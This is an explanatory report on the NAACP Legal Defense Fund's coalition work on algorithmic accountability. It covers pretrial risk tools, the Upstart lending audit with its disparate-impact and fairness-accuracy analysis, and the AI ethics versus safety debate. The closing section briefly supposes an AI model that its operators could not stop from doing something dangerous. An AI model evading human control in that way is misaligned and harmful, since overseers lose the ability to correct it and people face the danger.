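# The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the civil rights coalition on algorithmic accountability

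## The Legal Defense Fund and its allies: who does what

The Legal Defense Fund (LDF), formally the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, is an American civil rights law organization based in New York. Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, founded it in 1940. Its best-known victory is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court outlawed racial segregation in public schools. LDF works mainly on voting, education, housing, economic opportunity and criminal justice. Its work in these areas led it to algorithms, because lenders, landlords, employers and police departments now use software to score and sort people. The press release *LDF Encouraged by House Efforts to Acknowledge and Address Bias in AI* (2024) dates the organization's work on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2020 and gives fair lending and the surveillance of Black and Brown children as examples.

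LDF and the NAACP (National Association for the Advancement of Colored People) are separate organizations. The NAACP is a membership organization. LDF began as its legal arm and has had its own board and staff since 1957. The NAACP later built its own legal department, and in the 1980s it sued LDF over the use of the initials and lost. LDF now asks reporters to leave "NAACP" out of its name, and this request appears at the end of releases such as the Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Calls on HUD to Maintain Longstanding Civil Rights Enforcement Tool* (2026). The two organizations sign joint letters separately, and neither's signature commits the other.

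"Algorithmic accountability" means making those who build or use automated decision systems explain them, test them and answer for their effects. Fortune (2024) reported an everyday case in which a management company turned down Mary Louis's application for an apartment after a screening service called SafeRent scored her. The company told her that it took no appeals and could not override the result, so she had nobody to argue with until she sued. In court, SafeRent's lawyers argued that SafeRent was not liable because it did not make the final decision on tenants.

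### How the Table works

Much of the joint work on such systems has run through a forum called the Table. By 2010, the Ford Foundation, a large American grantmaker, had become concerned that companies and public agencies were making decisions about jobs, credit, housing and criminal justice with automated systems that few nonprofits had the expertise to examine. According to Ford's *Lessons from the Table*, the foundation brought together four civil rights groups, including the NAACP, and six organizations working on media justice or public interest technology in 2011. Ford lists LDF among the members that joined later, without giving a year, along with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Upturn, the Color Of Change Education Fund and Data & Society.

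The education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights hosts the Table. All the older civil rights groups at the Table already belonged to the Leadership Conference, a national coalition. The fund ran monthly meetings in Washington. At first the members mostly got to know one another. They helped design a poll on prison phone rates and surprise charges on phone bills, traveled together to watch focus groups, and went on a retreat in rural Maine.

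The Table later began to act through working groups. A member proposes a topic, volunteers to lead a group on it and recruits others, including outsiders with relevant expertise. The group reviews research, debates it, drafts a common position and asks the rest of the Table to endorse it. By 2018 and 2019 there were thirteen such groups, on subjects including pretrial algorithms, facial recognition and the census.

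This growth caused problems, and Ford is fairly frank about them. As the substantive work moved into the working groups, the monthly meetings of the full Table felt less productive, and some members worried that the Table was taking on too much. Groups devoted to grassroots organizing grew impatient with what they saw as an emphasis on legal detail and policy analysis. Staff sizes differed widely, and regular attendance was hardest for small organizations and those far from Washington. For a time, turnover also made it hard to keep the membership racially diverse. Ford paid for the Table and picked its host, so its account of these problems is easier to believe than its praise for the project, which deserves some skepticism.

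Ford advises running such a body as a collaboration rather than a formal coalition, because the members hold different positions. It considers a policy campaign by the whole Table unrealistic. A seat at the Table is therefore weak evidence of what an organization supports, and its signatures are better evidence because each group decides separately whether to sign each text.

### The principles of 2014 and 2020

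On February 27, 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data, fourteen organizations released the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. The Leadership Conference's announcement, *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), described the principles as the first public stand by national civil rights organizations on privacy and big data. The signers demanded an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, respect for constitutional limits such as search warrants, individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data.

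The ACLU's *When Big Data Becomes a Civil Rights Problem* (2014) described the Chicago police's software-generated "heat list" of roughly 400 people supposedly most likely to be involved in violent crime. The criteria were secret. One man on the list, who had committed no crime, reported that a police commander came to his door to tell him officers would be watching him.

The NAACP signed the 2014 principles, but LDF did not, possibly because it had not yet joined the Table. LDF, the NAACP and Upturn all signed the new version that the coalition issued in October 2020. Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) gives the text and its 26 signers. Data & Society, though a member of the Table, appears on neither list of signers.

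The largest addition in 2020 was the position that some surveillance technologies should never be used and that many high-stakes decisions are best made without an automated tool. In 2014 the signers had called for clear limits and audits to address the danger of profiling, an approach that assumes the tool stays in use. In 2020 they also asked for an accessible appeals process, which Louis lacked, wherever a technology has serious consequences for people. Under a new principle, technology should improve the lives of people who have suffered discrimination, not just avoid harming them.

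The 2014 signers demanded a right to see and correct false data, but the later version removed that demand's separate heading and explicit wording. The first version already called for judging systems by their effects. Neither version contains a threshold or a test, so a lender could not use either one to determine whether its model passes.

### What each ally contributes

The Leadership Conference convenes more than 240 member organizations. Since September 2023 it has run a Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which also writes to Congress in its own name. One such letter, sent to a House subcommittee, opposed federal override of state AI laws (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2025). The letterhead lists LDF, the NAACP and the ACLU as board members, but only the center's vice president signed the letter, so letters of this kind are poor evidence of anything LDF itself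 did.

LDF and its allies have acted jointly on Facebook. On June 1, 2020, LDF head Sherrilyn Ifill met Mark Zuckerberg by video with the heads of two other organizations, Vanita Gupta of the Leadership Conference and Rashad Robinson of Color Of Change. Facebook had left up posts by President Trump that the three regarded as calls for violence and voter suppression. Axios' *Civil rights leaders blast Facebook after meeting with Zuckerberg* (2020) quotes their joint statement, which called Zuckerberg's explanations "incomprehensible" and accused him of setting a dangerous precedent. Facebook replied that it was grateful for candid feedback. The dispute was over executives' decision about what to leave online, so it concerns the accountability of platforms more than that of scoring systems.

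Color Of Change, which describes itself as the largest online racial justice organization in the country, has more than a million members and specializes in public campaigns. On July 7, five weeks after the June meeting, Robinson met Zuckerberg again, this time for the advertising boycott Stop Hate for Profit. The heads of the NAACP, Free Press and the Anti-Defamation League joined him, as the NAACP's *Statement from Stop Hate For Profit on Meeting with Facebook* (2020) records. The same day, in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Readout of Civil Rights Leaders Call with Facebook* (2020), Ifill and Gupta reported on their own call with the company's leadership. They called Facebook's recent steps incremental and looked ahead to a civil rights audit of the company, due the next day. The boycott's leaders put pressure on Facebook's revenue, while LDF and the Leadership Conference pressed the company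 on its policies and the audit's findings. Both groups came away dissatisfied, which suggests that they differed more in method than in opinion.

The ACLU takes companies to court and to regulators. In September 2018 it filed charges against Facebook and ten advertisers with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, alleging that targeting tools had kept job ads from women and older men. It later joined a brief with Upturn and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, another national legal organization, in a California case about a 48-year-old woman who could not see certain life insurance ads because of her age or sex, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability*. The Lawyers' Committee also leads *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a suit over how Facebook and Instagram deliver ads.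 Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as new ground in algorithmic accountability. LDF also litigates, but its allies brought these cases.

The clearest recent example of LDF and the ACLU acting together is from June 2025, when both signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. The signers, who also included Color Of Change and Upturn, asked senators to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws.

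Upturn, a small Washington nonprofit, supplies technical research. It has done so since at least August 2016, when it published a study of predictive policing on the same day that 17 organizations issued a statement on the subject, as Common Dreams' *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016) reported. The ACLU's *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), a letter to the White House for which Upturn and the ACLU were the contacts, shows how advocates turn such research into legal demands. Citing Upturn's studies of hiring software, the signers of an accompanying memo on hiring pointed out that federal officials did not ask contractors which selection procedures they used during routine audits, and proposed that they do so. They also noted that, as of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on any complaint about the new hiring technologies.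 LDF signed neither the letter nor the memo. Its joint work with Upturn consists of the 2020 principles and the 2025 letter to the Senate.

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studies the social effects of data and automation. It has few documented links with LDF. Both belonged to the Table, and both joined 117 other organizations in signing a 2018 statement on pretrial algorithms, but there is no record of a project involving only the two.

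### Repair the tools or stop using them

The disagreement over method between the allies and their critics is also clearest in that 2018 statement. A pretrial risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that uses records such as earlier arrests and missed court dates to estimate how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Judges see the result when they decide whom to release. Many reformers had embraced the tools as a replacement for money bail, under which people who cannot pay stay in jail.

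LDF is listed 70th among the 119 signers of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*. The ACLU, the NAACP and Color Of Change also signed. Upturn is not on the list, although its managing director is quoted in the press release. Groups that wanted to abolish risk assessment tools and groups that would accept reforming them could both sign, because the statement called for jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using a tool, but also set six conditions for places that kept one. Under these conditions, a tool may recommend release or a hearing but never detention, and defense lawyers must be able to inspect and contest the inputs. In the longer explanation, the signers added that a jurisdiction should stop using a tool if an independent audit finds that the number of people in jail has not fallen.

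Monique Dixon gave LDF's reason in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*: biased policing produces biased data, which then make Black and Brown people look riskier than white people. Supporters of the tools replied that a given score predicts about the same rate of failure for people of every race, a property statisticians call calibration. In their brief *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Upturn researchers Robinson and Koepke (2019) accept that several widely used tools are calibrated and explain why this does not settle the dispute.

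In a hypothetical example, 40% of the people a tool labels "high risk" are arrested again, as are 10% of those it labels "low risk", whatever their race. The tool is calibrated, because each label corresponds to the same rate of rearrest for everybody. But police arrest one group more often, so half of its members get the high-risk label, compared with a fifth of the other group. Among people who are not arrested again, the tool flags 40% of the more heavily policed group (30 of every 75) and about 14% of the other (12 of every 84). Mistaken high-risk labels therefore fall mostly on the more heavily policed group. Scholars dispute whether to call this bias. Robinson and Koepke see an earlier problem, which is that an arrest record partly measures what police officers did.

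The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed a leading tool, rejected the 2018 statement. It replied that its tool only gives judges information they are free to ignore, and that early research pointed to less detention, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018). Some natural allies of the civil rights groups had also backed the tools. In 2017, five associations of public defenders and defense lawyers (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA) endorsed them, provided that safeguards were in place. In their revised *Joint Statement* (2019), the associations acknowledged the concerns about race and left the choice to local defenders and affected communities.

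Supporters compare the tools with judges' unaided hunches, which even a mediocre forecast may well beat. The civil rights groups' alternative is a rule that releases most people automatically and gives the rest a proper hearing. Robinson and Koepke could not settle the disagreement with the evidence available to them, because jurisdictions usually adopted a tool together with other reforms and nobody could isolate its effect.

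LDF has since gone further than the joint text. In its 2020 voter guide, *The Failures of Money Bail and the Need to Abolish It*, it called on prosecutors to support eliminating pretrial prediction tools "built on racially biased data". If arrest data carry the bias that Dixon described, that description fits practically all such tools. In lending, by contrast, LDF chose to improve prediction models rather than eliminate them, and took part in an audit of the online lender Upstart's model. The two positions are compatible if prediction tools are judged against the available alternative, because a court can release people without a forecast, whereas a lender has to judge somehow who will repay.

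### Whether LDF leads on technology policy

LDF did not sign several of the coalition's main texts on technology, including the letter that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) sent in July 2026 to a House Democratic commission on AI. The letterhead does, however, list LDF's president, Janai Nelson, as a director.

| Joint text | LDF | NAACP | Leadership Conference | ACLU | Upturn | Color Of Change | Data & Society |
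|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data principles, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pretrial statement, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revised principles, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House letter on AI, 2021 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senate letter on state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
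| House commission letter on AI, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Signatures are a crude measure of agreement, because a missing one can mean disagreement, a missed deadline or a preference for writing alone. Disagreement is unlikely to explain LDF's absence from the 2026 letter. The signers asked Congress to write protection against disparate impact (unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule) into AI law, and LDF was separately defending that protection the same year.

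Other evidence is consistent with the gaps in the signatures. In September 2026 the Leadership Conference's technology center published essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues in *Our Tech, Our Future*. The seven authors include a former chair of the EEOC and the head of the Lawyers' Committee, but nobody from LDF. *LDF 2026 Policy Priorities* (2026) lists fifteen aims under five headings. Only one aim, on discriminatory policing, names algorithmic systems, and technology has no heading of its own.

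The ACLU is openly seeking the leading role. The page for its second annual AI summit, *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026), lists as one purpose positioning the ACLU as "the leading civil rights organization" to look to for guidance. This is promotional copy and proves only ambition, though the need to state that goal suggests the ACLU's lead is not yet secure.

LDF has been adding expertise. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for the "Gender Shades" study of algorithmic bias, joined its board. MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini elected to the Legal Defense Fund Board of Directors* announced the appointment, and Linton (2025) reported it that November. Board members oversee an organization and do not usually write its policy, so the appointment is better evidence of LDF's direction than of its present capacity.

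LDF's stronger claim is in discrimination law. When the federal housing department proposed deleting its disparate impact rules in early 2026, LDF filed its own comment, which listed fighting biased algorithms in housing as one of the rules' uses.

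## How the disparate-impact test was applied to a lending algorithm

The disparate impact rules that LDF was defending in 2026 go back to a case it had argued itself, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Black workers at a North Carolina power plant challenged a company rule that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. These requirements had nothing to do with the work, and they kept out far more Black than white workers because the state had long discriminated against Black children in education. In a January 2026 paper published by the Leadership Conference's technology center, the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains notes that Duke Power introduced the tests on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect. But the workers did not have to prove a motive, because a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress had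 aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

Lawyers distinguish disparate impact of this kind from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, including through a close stand-in for it. In later cases the Court built a three-step test for disparate impact, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into employment law. In lending, federal rules known as Regulation B had covered disparate impact since 1977, as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2025) pointed out in a comment opposing its removal. The details vary between statutes and courts, but a case usually runs as follows:

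1. The plaintiff shows, normally with statistics, that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with less harm. This other practice is a "less discriminatory alternative" (LDA).

Bains argues that the test suits AI because few developers intend to discriminate, and because their models are often trade secrets or too complex for anyone to understand. Under the test, a plaintiff can start from the results, and developers have a reason to check those results before a court does.

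The argument is weaker for the last step, because a plaintiff generally needs the lender's data and some way of building rival models to show that a better model exists. LDF avoided this problem with Upstart by negotiating an audit. The test also lets a lender keep a harmful model that serves a real need if nobody finds a better one, so it does not address the coalition's separate view that some tools should not be used at all.

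### The complaint against Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that assesses applicants and sets interest rates for personal loans made by partner banks. Since 2014 its model has used machine learning and information about education alongside ordinary credit records, with the aim of reaching people with short credit histories. Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one and cut average rates by 16%, with similar gains for every racial group it tested. The CFPB did not replicate the analysis.

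In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a nonprofit that works on student debt, published the report "Educational Redlining". Its researchers had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker, changing the college but keeping income, savings and job the same. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

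Upstart objected that SBPC had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one person's credit report, and that both the report and the model had changed in that time. Upstart estimated that these changes explained about half of the price differences. SBPC denied that they affected its findings. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later audited Upstart, took no position on the dispute in its first report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), which is mainly a history of the case.

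Upstart told a group of senators that it had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average admission test scores of their incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. On July 30, 2020, LDF and SBPC sent Upstart a demand letter arguing that test scores differ by race for reasons unrelated to merit, and that Upstart had brought this disparity into its lending. In its announcement of the letter, the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020) said that the algorithm likely violated both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

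Other lenders had faced objections to using college-wide averages. In 2014 a federal bank regulator barred the student lender Sallie Mae from using the default rate at an applicant's school. The National Consumer Law Center's *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination* (2025) lists a model with a similar variable, which was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

Upstart dropped the test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats it the same as a college outside the group whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for the rest. Upstart made these changes before the audit began, and the auditors did not test their effect, so the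 audit's findings neither confirm nor refute the complaint about the earlier model.

The parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on December 1. Upstart admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for an independent monitor and to adopt the monitor's recommendations. LDF and SBPC promised not to sue Upstart under the two lending statutes while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and sue over the alleged discrimination, but they could not ask a court to enforce the recommendation.

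The monitor was Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm in Washington, which brought in the machine learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin. The firm had final authority over the content of its reports but could not publish Upstart's specific test results. It issued four public reports under the same title between April 2021 and March 2024.

### What the monitor found

Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses. According to Relman Colfax's second report (2021), the monitor then compared approvals using the adverse impact ratio (AIR), one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's.

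In an invented example, a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85. This passes the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from employment law that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. It fails the monitor's stricter threshold of 0.90, so the lender would have to look for a better model. The monitor chose this threshold because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, whereas an employer often cannot tell in advance whether a different hiring procedure would work.

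Upstart's adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below the 0.90 threshold in early 2021. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found the same in data up to early 2022. The exact figure is confidential. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above the threshold, as did those of the other groups tested.

The monitor found no practically significant gaps in price. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates on average, but each difference was below the monitor's cutoff of 0.30 standard deviations. Price and approval are closely linked at Upstart because the platform turns down an applicant when the calculated rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. The same model could therefore produce a larger approval gap at a bank with a low maximum and a larger price gap at a bank with a high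 one.

Such a gap does not prove that a lender broke the law. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, because the usual credit criteria can cause a disparity that a better model would reduce. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, "including credit scores". That may well be true, but the legal test still requires a lender to replace a model if a workable alternative would do less harm.

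The monitor also checked for disparate treatment by looking for variables that acted as close proxies for race. It built simple models to predict borrowers' estimated race from Upstart's variables, and scored them from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1, which penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. Guessing from each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. With all of Upstart's variables, two models scored only 0.495 and 0.480, and no single variable stood out. The method could detect a strong link. When the monitor used it to predict whether borrowers were 62 or older, the score rose from 0.062 to 0.557. Further tests suggested that those variables helped predict repayment for reasons other than age.

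The result for race applies only to individual variables. Upstart's model combines its inputs into new variables during training, and two inputs that are harmless separately could together act as a proxy for race. The monitor, Relman Colfax, could not inspect these combinations and reported that it found no evidence of proxies but could not rule them out.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

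The monitor assumed, without examining whether Upstart could prove it, that accurate prediction of default and early repayment would count as a legitimate need for the model. It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, dropped some of them, adjusted the model's settings and compared the results with the existing "baseline" model.

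Among the candidate models in the third report, Model 2 improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, but its error score was 4.8 points worse than the baseline's. Model 4 brought every group's ratio to 0.90 or above, but its error score was 15.3 points worse. The monitor would likely have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart disagreed with the monitor's method for deciding how much extra error was acceptable.

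In another invented example, the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. An alternative model would raise the lender's approval rate for Black applicants from 34% to 37%, which lifts the adverse impact ratio (AIR) from 0.85 to about 0.93. The lender tests both models on five sets of past loans, where a lower error score means a more accurate model.

| Test set | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
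|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The baseline's error varies from one set to the next, so its average of 1,000 is uncertain. A standard calculation gives an uncertainty of 10 points either way, the same as the monitor found for Upstart's real model. On fresh data, the average would fall between 990 and 1,010 about 68% of the time, a range the monitor called the "uncertainty interval". The alternative's average of 1,005 is inside this range, so the monitor would consider the alternative good enough.

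Upstart compared the two models' errors on each test set. A difficult set raises both errors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared noise. The alternative model's error was 4 to 6 points higher on every set. By this method, the alternative is reliably less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

The monitor argued that Upstart already accepts some uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so it could hardly call a loss of accuracy smaller than that uncertainty unacceptable. It also cited the official commentary on Regulation B, under which a practice may be illegal if the lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. That wording does not clearly require identical accuracy. Upstart replied that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that fund its loans are highly sensitive to errors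 about risk.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters. The monitor's interval is also a rather poor measure of whether the difference matters, because it shrinks as a lender adds test sets, while the cost of a given error stays the same. With 15 sets, Relman Colfax calculated an interval of about 5 points, though it thought this was too narrow. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would barely have passed.

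Estimates of the practical consequences are more useful, but they are mixed. Model 2 was practically as good as the baseline at predicting default alone. In a separate experiment, the monitor trained simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This comparison is suggestive at best because the monitor had used some later data to choose the fairer model's variables.

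Model 2 would have reduced the expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors by about 3.6%, if the baseline's predictions were correct. Upstart would have earned more in fees, since 3.7% more applicants would have accepted loans. The monitor doubted the profit estimate because the calculation assumed the baseline was accurate and left out rejected applicants who would have repaid, but it acknowledged that a court might count the estimate in Upstart's favor. A loss of that size may not be trivial for a company that has to keep attracting investors.

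Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so it could not adopt Model 2 as it stood. The monitor recommended applying its method to future versions instead. According to Relman Colfax's fourth report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations. It improved the tests it runs before each model update, accepted 0.90 as the threshold for starting a search, and limited the influence of variables such as graduation year that might reveal an applicant's age.

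Upstart refused to use the uncertainty interval to decide whether an alternative was good enough. It had also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities and helps correct them. It planned to use this technique against approval gaps only when the adverse impact ratio (AIR) fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. The monitor wanted it used whenever the AIR fell below 0.90.

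The refusal mattered because developers tune a baseline model to their chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal accuracy may search elaborately for alternatives and never change its model. The monitor warned that such testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

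Upstart also proposed a special program that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, which lending law allowed at the time. LDF and SBPC declined to take part in the program or endorse it.

Upstart's refusal gave LDF and SBPC grounds under the agreement to end it and sue. But a lawsuit would have been risky because the monitor they had chosen had acknowledged that a court could accept Upstart's standard.

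The parties presented the outcome together in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). Nat Hoopes of Upstart said the monitor had confirmed that the model had no pricing disparities and no variables that "implicate" race. That overstates the findings, since the monitor had found small price gaps and could not rule out hidden proxies. LDF's Ashok Chandran concluded that regulators needed to give more guidance. Upstart joined LDF, SBPC and the monitor in asking regulators to explain how lenders should search for alternatives and when they should adopt one. Federal agencies have since moved to withdraw disparate impact rules.

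### Who should search for an alternative

The Upstart audit depended on Upstart agreeing to open its model to outsiders. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to search for less discriminatory models when they build or use predictive models in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Two of the five authors, Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu, worked at Upturn, LDF's ally in the coalition, and the other three were academic researchers.

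They start from the observation that, for most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. A company that settles on the first good model it finds therefore has no basis for calling the resulting disparity unavoidable. The company is also in the best position to look for a model with less disparity, because it has the data and can compare models during development. A duty to search would relieve plaintiffs of much of the burden they now carry at the last step of the test.

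*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) examines how far such a duty could go. Solon Barocas also co-wrote the earlier proposal, and the paper mostly refines it. It points out that a model can look fairer and equally accurate on the data used to find it, then lose that advantage with new applicants. It also identifies mathematical and computational limits on the search, but argues that companies can still search usefully. It concludes that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. On that view, a court could use both the monitor's interval and Upstart's direct comparison as evidence, but would still have to judge whether the loss of accuracy was large enough to justify turning down more Black applicants.

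## Present harms and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The Upstart audit dealt with a present harm, since a model already in use approved Black applicants less often than white ones. Researchers and advocates disagree about how much attention such harms deserve compared with the dangers of more powerful systems. The two sides are loosely defined communities that, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both formed in the mid-2010s. People in "AI ethics" study fairness, accountability and the harms that current systems cause. People in "AI safety" study how to keep very capable systems under human control, because they fear that losing it could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction.

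The two communities also look for different causes. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that build old inequalities into new systems. For Upstart's first model, a safety researcher would ask whether it was pursuing the goal its designers intended, and an ethics researcher would ask why a lender was using college test scores that differ by race.

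### From the 2023 quarrel to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

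Critics pointed instead to problems AI was already causing, which Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* summarized as algorithmic harm, exploited labor, stolen data and heavy use of resources. *Nature*'s editors joined these critics that June, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some signers of the extinction statement cared about both kinds of harm. The computer scientist Scott Niekum, one of them, spoke in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) of threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe.

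The safety side has since gained political influence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute circulated a new letter against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. In a poll released with it, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should build such a system until it is provably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025). According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials spent months dismissing security concerns about AI, then changed their tone after the company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By early June the president had ordered voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models. Meanwhile, the administration was attacking state rules against algorithmic bias.

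### Where LDF stands

LDF does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction or loss of control, so its place in the dispute can only be inferred from its work, all of which concerns present harms. When a House task force published a report on AI in December 2024, LDF's policy director, Demetria McCain, responded in a statement. She cited the surveillance and aggressive policing of Black communities, and discrimination in hiring and health care. She also welcomed the task force's view that federal regulators should use the authority they already have.

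The release warned that AI can worsen racial bias "even when the algorithms are accurate". LDF's concern therefore goes beyond technical error. A model can predict loan defaults correctly and still pass on the effects of past discrimination, because that discrimination affects who defaults.

A year later, in a joint statement on state AI laws, LDF's president, Janai Nelson, gave a similar list: employment, housing, public safety and education. She also referred to "the dangers of AI" and to public safety and well-being in general. In a statement about discrimination, these phrases are too vague to count as a position on catastrophic risk.

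Joy Buolamwini's seat on LDF's board is another link to AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller cite her "Gender Shades" study among the field's work on fairness. Some prominent ethics researchers also attack AI safety as a movement, but neither LDF statement contains such criticism.

### The case for present harms, and the reply

Present harms have identifiable victims. Mary Louis knew which company had refused her an apartment and which service had scored her. These harms also fall under laws that courts have applied for decades, and an outsider with the right data can check whether a complaint is true, as the monitor did at Upstart. In the Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), Chiraag Bains says that AI has left "the realm of science fiction" and already screens job applications.

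The Upstart audit also helps to answer what Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", a common complaint from engineers that AI ethics' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The monitor's threshold was a number that Upstart could adopt, and even the impasse that ended the audit was over a specific question.

There is also a tactical argument for emphasizing present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement and that concern rises when people hear about harms that could affect their own lives. Their examples are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, so the study supports talking about near-term harms in general more than LDF's focus on race.

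People worried about loss of control can reply that tests of group outcomes don't measure the risk they care about. A model that treats every group identically gets a perfect adverse impact ratio of 1.0 even if its operators couldn't stop it from doing something dangerous, and a disaster that struck everyone equally would show no disparity. Discrimination law is also slow and usually takes effect after somebody has been hurt. Upstart replaced its model during the four years between the first report on the company and the end of the audit.

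Rapid progress has strengthened this reply since 2023, when critics could describe the dangers as hypothetical. Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law for the Institute for Law & AI, points to what he calls the "unprecedented cyber capabilities" of Mythos and wants Congress to regulate the most advanced models directly. He considers the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, the best federal framework so far for the safety of these models, though he objects to its treatment of state laws.

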